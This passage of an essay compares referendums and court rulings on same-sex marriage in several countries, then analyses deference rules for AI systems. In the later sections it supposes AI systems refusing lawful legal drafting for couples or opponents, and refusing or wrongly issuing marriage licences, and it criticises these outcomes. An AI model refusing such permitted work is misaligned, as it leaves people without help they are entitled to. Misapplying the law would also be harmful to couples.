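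The researchers also compared the 2015 vote with a 1992 referendum on access to abortion abroad, following each age group over the 23 years. In 2015, people who had been 18 to 24 in 1992 voted much like others in their forties, and the generations after them were more liberal. The researchers take this as evidence that younger generations were replacing conservative ones. But the two votes were on different issues, so the comparison cannot establish how many individuals changed their minds.

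Views on abortion, immigration and whether children need both a father and a mother predicted how people voted, while views on taxes did not. The question about parents is so close to the No campaign's argument that the answers may restate people's votes rather than explain them. People dissatisfied with the government were more likely to vote No, even though the opposition parties also backed the amendment.

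People who knew more about the Convention were somewhat more likely to vote Yes. Elkink and colleagues think its deliberations influenced the wider public, but supporters may have followed the news about it more closely. People visited by Yes canvassers were more likely to vote but no more likely to vote Yes, so canvassing seems to have affected turnout and not opinion. This counts against Doyle's view that conversations won people over, though the survey did not ask about talks with friends and relatives, which were probably more persuasive than talks with canvassers.

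### Whether Ireland managed without courts

No court ordered Ireland to allow same-sex marriage, and Dunne, the one Irish judge who ruled on the question, refused to. But it is hard to imagine the referendum happening while sex between men was still a crime, and a European court forced the government to change that law with its Norris judgment. Dunne noted that nobody had suggested marriage could include same-sex couples before that judgment. Ireland would surely have repealed the old offences eventually, since most of western Europe already had, but its politicians had shown no hurry to do so. Foreign courts also mattered to Zappone and Gilligan, who could marry in Vancouver only because British Columbia's judges had ruled for same-sex couples that year.

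Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison with the United States. The hardest American cases, such as Hawaii and Iowa, concerned what a court should do when most people opposed same-sex marriage, whereas Ireland voted when a majority already supported it. A newspaper poll had found support at about two-thirds of the public in 2010, so couples waited five years after most people agreed with them. Ireland recognised Zappone and Gilligan's marriage twelve years after their wedding, and same-sex couples could marry there more than eleven years later than in Massachusetts.

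Ireland's divorce referendums are a better guide than the 2015 vote to what happens when a cause lacks majority support. Voters kept the constitutional ban on divorce by nearly two to one in 1986, then removed it in 1995 by a margin of about 9,000 votes. In the nine years between, people whose marriages had failed could not remarry.

The strongest argument for Ireland's use of a referendum is public acceptance. Doyle argues that opponents could not blame judges or an out-of-touch elite for the result, and that a large public vote affirmed gay people in a way that a court ruling could not have. Judge Sutton and Chief Justice Roberts hoped for something similar in the United States. Ryan accepts this benefit but points out that a minority had to pay for an anxious national campaign to persuade everyone else, and that a defeat would have hurt them badly.

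Doyle does not recommend the Irish route to other countries. He thinks it built consensus because politicians believed the law required a referendum and had to approve the amendment themselves before the vote. When politicians choose a referendum to avoid responsibility, he expects the harm of the campaign without the consensus. He also doubts that referendums encourage compromise, because a campaign needs a simple message. Roberts had praised democratic lawmaking for its religious exemptions, but the Irish amendment contained none. Parliament protected religious celebrants in a later statute.

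### Votes and rulings elsewhere

Other countries reached different results depending on who acted first and whether anyone could overrule them.

| Country | Who acted first | Popular vote | Turnout, percent | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Voters, by petition | 2013: 66 percent for limiting marriage to a man and a woman | 38 | The limit, with a separate status for same-sex couples |
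| Australia | Voters, in a government survey | 2017: 62 percent for same-sex marriage | 80 | Same-sex marriage |
| Switzerland | Parliament, then voters | 2021: 64 percent for same-sex marriage | 53 | Same-sex marriage |
| Slovenia | Parliament, then voters, then a court | 2015: 63 percent against same-sex marriage | 36 | Same-sex marriage, from 2022 |
| Taiwan | A court, then voters, then parliament | 2018: about 70 percent for keeping the Civil Code's definition | 55 | Same-sex marriage, under a separate law |

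Croatia's referendum most closely resembles the votes held in American states in 2004. A Catholic-backed group petitioned to define marriage in the constitution as the union of a man and a woman, and voters approved the definition in December 2013. The following year parliament created life partnerships, which gave same-sex couples nearly all the rights of marriage, but not joint adoption. The definition has survived partly because an ordinary statute cannot override the constitution. Similar votes in Slovakia in 2015 and Romania in 2018 failed because turnout was too low.

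In Slovenia, parliament legalised same-sex marriage in March 2015, but opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum that December. Voters rejected the law on a turnout of only 36 percent. Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, found 54 percent of Slovenians in favour of same-sex marriage earlier that year and 62 percent in 2019. In July 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to three that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was discrimination, and couples could marry at once. Overriding the referendum was easier than it would have been in Croatia, because Slovenian voters had rejected a statute rather than changed the constitution. Most Slovenians probably supported same-sex marriage by 2022, so the ruling is better seen as ending a delay than as defying the public.

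Australia's parliament could have legalised same-sex marriage at any time, but the governing coalition was divided, and in 2017 it surveyed all voters by post. According to I-CONnect's *The constitutional referendum in comparative perspective*, most Australian politicians and academics had dismissed the idea of a constitutional referendum like Ireland's. The survey was voluntary and not binding, but after 61.6 percent of respondents said yes, parliament passed a law within a month. Doyle objects that the survey spared one party an awkward vote by making gay people endure the campaign. That criticism seems fair, although the survey broke a deadlock that had lasted for years.

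Switzerland is a stronger example than Ireland of a country that legalised same-sex marriage without the courts, because Swiss judges cannot strike down federal statutes. Parliament passed a same-sex marriage law in December 2020, opponents forced a referendum, and every canton voted in favour in September 2021. Same-sex couples could marry from July 2022, eighteen years after they could in Massachusetts.

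Taiwan had the sharpest conflict between judges and voters. In May 2017 its constitutional court held that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was unconstitutional and gave parliament two years to act. Opponents then put two questions on the ballot for November 2018, and supporters added one. *Preference about Laws for the Legal Recognition of Same-Sex Relationships* (Yen, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports that 70 percent of voters wanted the Civil Code to limit marriage to a man and a woman, 58 percent wanted to protect same-sex couples by other means, and 30 percent wanted same-sex marriage in the Code. Official figures based on valid votes are a few points higher for all three.

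In May 2019 Taiwan's parliament obeyed both the court and the voters by leaving the Civil Code unchanged and passing a separate act that let same-sex couples marry with most of the rights of opposite-sex couples. This resembled Vermont's solution of 2000, except that Taiwan's couples were legally married.

The referendums seem to have lowered supporters' expectations. Yen and colleagues recruited people through Facebook before the court's ruling and again just after the votes. Among non-heterosexual participants who favoured legal recognition, the share who wanted to change the Civil Code itself fell from 79 to 58 percent. Both groups were volunteers and were not necessarily the same people, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall could reflect acceptance of the result or fear that asking for more would bring nothing.

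Support for same-sex marriage in Taiwan later grew, but surveys differ on how much. Government surveys found 37 percent in favour in 2018 and about 60 percent in 2021, while the Pew Research Center found 45 percent in favour and 43 percent opposed in 2023. The court ruling and the heavy referendum defeat that followed it did not cause a lasting collapse in support.

In November 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states must recognise same-sex marriages that EU citizens entered while living in another member state. The ruling applies to countries that do not let same-sex couples marry, such as Croatia, but does not require them to legalise same-sex marriage.

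Japan may be the next country to allow same-sex marriage. Five of six high court rulings there found it unconstitutional to exclude same-sex couples from marriage, while the sixth, in Tokyo in November 2025, upheld the exclusion. News On Japan's *Same-Sex Couples Await Landmark Supreme Court Ruling* describes one of the couples, Machi and Teresa Sakata, who married in Oregon in 2015 and are raising a daughter in Kyoto. In December 2026 they were still waiting for the Supreme Court to rule. A family court in Amagasaki had just accepted two other women's French marriage as valid in Japan, which their lawyer believed to be a first, according to The Straits Times' *Japan court recognises same-sex marriage of couple wed in France* (2026). About two-thirds of Japanese adults supported same-sex marriage in Pew's 2023 survey, so a Supreme Court ruling for the couples would challenge parliament's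 inaction more than public opinion.

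## How an AI system deferring to popular votes would have treated the issue

Companies that build AI systems have to decide which moral views the systems should act on. One suggestion is to leave this to the public, either by holding a vote on a system's principles or by averaging many people's judgments. That would stop a company from imposing its views on users, but majorities change their minds. Virginia voters banned same-sex marriage in 2006 and voted to protect it in 2026, so a system that followed them would have switched from opposing same-sex marriage to supporting it.

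### Two ways of voting on an AI system's values

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults to choose principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's proposals, such as that the AI should not lie. Anthropic then trained a language model to prefer responses that fitted the most widely accepted proposals.

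A bare majority could not get a statement adopted. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂

If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large group accept a statement, 67.5 percent of people agree, but the score is only 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's existing list of principles, so the cut-off was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each. The researchers wanted to guard against the "tyranny of the majority", and the method does stop a majority from adopting a principle that a minority rejects, but it also lets a minority block a principle that would protect someone else.

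None of the 75 resulting principles mentioned marriage. They required the model to be as law-abiding as possible, to treat everyone equally and to encourage acceptance of people of different religions and sexual orientations. People on both sides of the marriage dispute could have accepted these requirements and still disagreed about what they meant for a couple asking for a licence the day after Proposition 8 passed. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

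Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that keeps up with changing moral views without expensive retraining. It works in three stages:

1. Developers ask many people to choose between pairs of answers, and use the choices to build a scoring model for each person. Every personal model combines the same few basic scoring functions in different proportions, so adding someone new only means estimating a few weights.
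2. When a question comes in, the AI drafts several answers. A "jury" of personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, developers put a smaller set of questions to new people and add them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman tested this on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One question was whether marriage should be defined as a lifelong union of a man and a woman with the husband as head of the household. The 16th-century juries usually chose an answer that made the husband a ruler and condemned "unnatural couplings". The 20th-century juries chose a milder defence of the husband's authority, and the 21st-century juries rejected the definition, partly because of how it treated same-sex couples.

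When a jury had equal numbers from each century, the winner depended on the voting rule. The 16th-century favourite won most often under plurality voting, which counts first choices, and instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest answers in turn, though it won fewer than half of the trials under each. The 20th-century favourite usually won under the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland's method, which compares answers two at a time. A modern answer was not the most frequent winner under any rule, although a third of the jurors came from the 21st century.

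Freedman set each century's typical weights by hand and acknowledges that the single-century results largely follow from those weights, so the demonstration is not evidence of what people in the past believed. The effect of the voting rule is more interesting because real polls on same-sex marriage can produce it too.

A jury that includes members from earlier periods also lags behind the public. Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the current population's. One part of the limit is (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2, where *ω* is the number of periods the jurors come from and *δ* is the most that values can change in one period. As a rough analogy, if a jury had equal numbers from each of the last ten years and support for same-sex marriage rose steadily, the jury's average view would be four and a half years old. At the General Social Survey's pace of 1.67 points a year, the jury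 would understate support by about 7.5 points. Kastellec dates the first national majority to 2011, so this jury would not have had a majority in favor until around the time of *Obergefell*.

### Four deference rules on six dates

A deference rule tells an AI system whose decision to follow on a disputed question. A designer could choose any of these:

- Follow the latest binding popular vote in the place concerned.
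- Follow what most residents currently want, according to the best available polls.
- Follow the law as courts state it, including any new statute or amendment in force.
- Act only on what all the main opinion groups accept.

The table gives each rule's answer to whether same-sex couples should be able to marry. The answers are inferred from the historical record, not from tests of an AI model.

| Place and date | Latest binding vote | Poll majority | Law as courts state it | Agreement across groups |
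|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 5 November 2008 | No | Too close to say | No new marriages | None |
| Iowa, late April 2009 | No vote to follow | No | Yes | None |
| Ireland, June 2015 | Yes | Yes | Not yet | None |
| Virginia, November 2006 | No | Probably no | No | None |
| Virginia, October 2014 | No | Probably yes | Yes | None |
| Virginia, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

In Virginia, the first three rules all pointed against same-sex marriage in 2006 and all pointed towards it twenty years later. (The "probably" entries rest on national polls, which found 42 percent in favour in 2006 and 55 percent in 2014.) In between, the rules gave conflicting results. A federal ruling opened marriage to same-sex couples in October 2014, but the 2006 vote remained the latest for another twelve years. Most Virginians favoured same-sex marriage by 2021, but they could not vote on the ban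 again until the legislature let them. A system that follows the latest vote can therefore be badly out of date even if its designer cares only about majority rule.

Iowa had never voted on the question, so a vote-following system would have needed a fallback rule. If it had used polls, its answer could have depended on the voting method it applied to them, a technical choice that few Iowans would ever have heard about. In the 2008 *Des Moines Register* poll that the Iowa Supreme Court cited, 28 percent supported same-sex marriage, 30 percent preferred civil unions and 32 percent opposed both. Under plurality voting, "neither" wins. But suppose that supporters of marriage preferred civil unions to neither, and that people opposed to both preferred civil unions to marriage. Civil unions then beat marriage by 62 to 28 and "neither" by 58 to 32, so they win under Copeland's method. They also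 win an instant runoff, because marriage is eliminated first and its supporters' votes transfer to civil unions.

In California, where polls showed no clear majority, a system that deferred to the courts would have sided with the voters, because Proposition 8 had become part of the state constitution and no judge had yet ruled on whether it was valid. Courts usually give a vote whatever force the constitution gives it, so deferring to courts can also mean deferring to votes.

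Even in Ireland, following the popular vote would have differed from following the law, though only in timing. Voters approved same-sex marriage in May 2015, but couples could not marry until November, after parliament had changed the marriage law. A system that treated the referendum as a direct instruction would have issued licences in June that no court would have recognised.

The fourth rule gives the same answer throughout. If the two groups are American political parties, Gallup's figures for May 2026 give a score of 0.87 × 0.37, or 0.32. Even in 2021 and 2022, when Republican support peaked at 55 percent, the score could not have passed 0.55. Opposition to same-sex marriage would have scored even lower in those years.

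The result also depends heavily on how voters are grouped. Ireland's amendment won in 42 of 43 constituencies, but multiplying the 43 yes shares together gives a tiny number. Even if 99 percent of voters in every constituency had said yes, the score would have been about 0.65, below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used for two groups. A system that waited for agreement would also favor whatever law was already in place. In Virginia, it would have kept the ban on same-sex marriage in 2006 and kept same-sex marriage legal in 2026.

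### Speaking, drafting and official acts

Someone might ask an AI system whether same-sex marriage is right, ask it for help with a petition or a legal brief, or apply to it for a marriage licence. A designer could use different deference rules for these tasks.

The case for deference is strongest for official acts. Gavin Newsom licensed same-sex couples in San Francisco when state law forbade it, and Kim Davis refused licences in Kentucky when federal law required them. Both put their own judgment above the law, and courts stopped them. People who admire one of these officials but not the other need a reason that does not depend on their views about same-sex marriage, and the obvious candidate is that officials should follow the law as courts state it. Following that rule also protects couples from finding out later that they are not married, as happened in San Francisco. An AI system used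 in every county clerk's office could repeat either official's mistake on a much larger scale, harming couples by issuing invalid licences or by refusing licences to those entitled to them.

An AI system that also deferred to polls when asked to draft legal documents would have turned away the three couples who sued Hawaii in 1991, because a survey three years earlier had found that about one American in nine supported same-sex marriage. A system that deferred to the latest vote would have refused to help with the federal case against California's Proposition 8, or with the Maine petition that led voters in 2012 to reverse their 2009 rejection of same-sex marriage.

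Opponents of same-sex marriage would have lost as much from a system that deferred to courts as supporters would have from one that deferred to popular votes. It would not have helped opponents campaign for Proposition 8 after the California Supreme Court ruled against them, or collect signatures against *Goodridge* in Massachusetts. Today it would refuse to draft a brief asking the Supreme Court to overrule *Obergefell*. Votes and precedents change partly because people argue against them, so if AI systems only help defend the current result, mistakes become harder to correct, whichever side they favour. A system could issue marriage licences strictly according to the law and still help anyone with a lawful petition, while refusing to invent evidence for it.

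Deferring to votes makes the least sense when someone asks what is right. Under the latest-vote rule, a system in Virginia would have had to tell people on 2 November 2026 that same-sex marriage was wrong, and two days later that it was right. Hardly anyone on either side thinks the vote changed whether it was right. The system could instead report the vote accurately, set out the arguments and label any view of its own as a view.

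The big developers mostly avoid the problem by having their models withhold opinions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them by default to give balanced information on contested political questions and not to volunteer opinions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also ask for a fair account of the significant views, but let a model say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. The model that Anthropic trained on publicly chosen principles also seems to have been reticent, since it declined political questions more often than a comparison model. Under rules like these, the answer to a user's question about the marriage bans in 2004 would have depended on whether the developer saw the bans as a political dispute or as a violation of rights, which was much of what the two sides were arguing about.

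### Whether an AI should follow moral change or anticipate it

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, sees value in voting because the principles an AI system follows gain legitimacy if people have actively endorsed them and each person had an equal say. But he warns against tying AI too closely to "the morality of the present moment", because past societies accepted serious injustices and present ones may be doing the same. He adds that people have preferences about how others live, including about their sexuality, and that counting those preferences automatically can restrict others' freedom. Most people who voted on the marriage bans were voting on someone else's marriage, though opponents of same-sex marriage would answer that marriage is a public institution in which everyone has a stake.

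One of Gabriel's alternatives uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. That might favour same-sex marriage, since anyone behind the veil could turn out to be gay. But someone who accepted Hawaii's argument in *Baehr* could reply that anyone could also turn out to be a child, and that children do best with their own mother and father. The veil keeps people from favouring their own interests, but they could still disagree about what is good for children.

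A more ambitious idea is for AI to learn how moral views change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, argue that a system which merely follows current values tends to reinforce the status quo. They trained language models on texts from each century since the 13th to stand in for people of the time, and used them to set three challenges for other AI systems:

- keep up with values as they change
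- predict where values will go next
- avoid entrenching current values when people and AI influence each other

In the last two, a system scores better the closer it gets, or brings people, to the values of later centuries.

Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls had been rising since 1996, so a predictor built in 2022 would probably have extrapolated that trend and missed the decline that followed. Even a correct forecast would not show that the later view was better, and people who oppose same-sex marriage presumably see the recent decline as progress. *ProgressGym* also moves in steps of a century, which is too coarse for a change that took about thirty years.

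Suppose an AI system repeats the majority view to millions of people who ask about same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck's work on *Obergefell* suggests that this could at least change what people think others believe. The next poll would then partly measure the system's influence, but the system would treat the result as new evidence of what the public wants.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as a target for AI systems. They point out that majorities in many countries reject gay people, so a system that followed local opinion might have to treat same-sex attraction as an illness or leave same-sex couples out of its answers. They would require every AI system to meet minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to local values only within those limits.

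That minimum would rule out calling homosexuality an illness, because the claim is false, but it may not settle anything about marriage. Kazeev and Phan allow adaptation where no external benchmark makes one side right, and a person can argue for or against same-sex marriage accurately, honestly and lawfully. They also distinguish respect for the rule of law from approval of every statute. Their proposal therefore settles some of the examples that motivate it, but may leave the system deferring to local opinion on the definition of marriage.

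### Telling moral change from noise

Any system that updates its values has to decide which changes to take seriously. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who had chosen which of two hypothetical patients should get the only kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same case came up again, people changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and did so more often when the case was hard. AI models were also worse at predicting the choices of people who changed their answers a lot.

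Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

Lee and Mutz found similar instability on marriage, with 16 to 29 percent of their panel changing their answer between one survey and the next. Some of that was surely noise. But most of the changes were towards more recognition, and random error is present in every survey, so it cannot explain a rise that lasted for decades. The long trend doesn't prove that people reflected carefully, since some may have gone along with their friends. And a two-week kidney study is weak evidence of how people change their minds over twenty years.

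Short-term movements are harder to interpret. In 2026, after three small annual declines in Gallup's figure, a system that updated every year would already have shifted, perhaps because of sampling error, while one that averaged the last ten years would hardly have changed even if the fall was real. Freedman's analysis has the same trade-off, because including jurors from more periods makes the sample larger and steadier but less current.

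Sometimes there are no polls to consult. The General Social Survey, for example, did not ask about same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2004. In 2023 Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee trained language models on the survey's answers from 1972 to 2021 to estimate how people would have answered questions in years when they weren't asked, including questions about same-sex marriage. The models did well on questions that the survey had asked in other years and much worse on questions absent from their training data. Such models can help reconstruct opinion in 1996, but a system working in 1996 could not have learned from the later answers.

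Estimating public opinion is also a different task from deciding how to act on it. Nobody appears to have tested a current model by giving it only the information available on dates like the six in the table, then recording its answers, which documents it would draft and which marriage licences it would issue.

### Why an AI system is not a court

Someone can think the Iowa Supreme Court was right to go against public opinion without wanting an AI system to be able to do the same. Iowa's judges had a constitutional mandate to decide the case. They heard both sides and published their reasons, and Iowans could respond by amending the constitution or by voting the judges out, as they did with three justices in 2010. Voters in Hawaii and California overrode their courts by amendment. If an AI system had disregarded Virginia's 2006 vote, no constitution would have authorised it to do so, and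 Virginians could not have voted it out.

An AI system that deferred to popular votes might also have been wrong. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a discriminatory policy does not become just by being popular, but that people may accuse a model that resists popular prejudice of failing to represent human values. Neuman also cautions that a model which consistently favours rights and inclusion may have picked up the outlook of educational and technology institutions, or of its own safety training, instead of reaching a neutral judgment. A model trained mostly on writing from the 1950s would presumably lean the other way, and might produce equally fluent arguments.

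State courts disagreed with one another in the 2000s, so people could see what happened in Massachusetts before New York decided. The best evidence that same-sex marriage did not reduce other marriages comes from comparing states that changed their laws at different times. One AI system making the same decision everywhere would also have made that comparison impossible, and if it had made a mistake, the mistake would have affected every state.

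But a fully obedient system has drawbacks that human officials sometimes reduce. California's governor and attorney general enforced Proposition 8 but would not defend it in court, which is partly why the judgment against it became final. Software that only carries out instructions would never refuse in this way. A clerk's office could reduce the difference by having the system flag any case where the law appears to be misapplied or open to serious challenge, and pass it to a named official. The official would still have to follow the law, but the couple would have a person they could argue with and sue.
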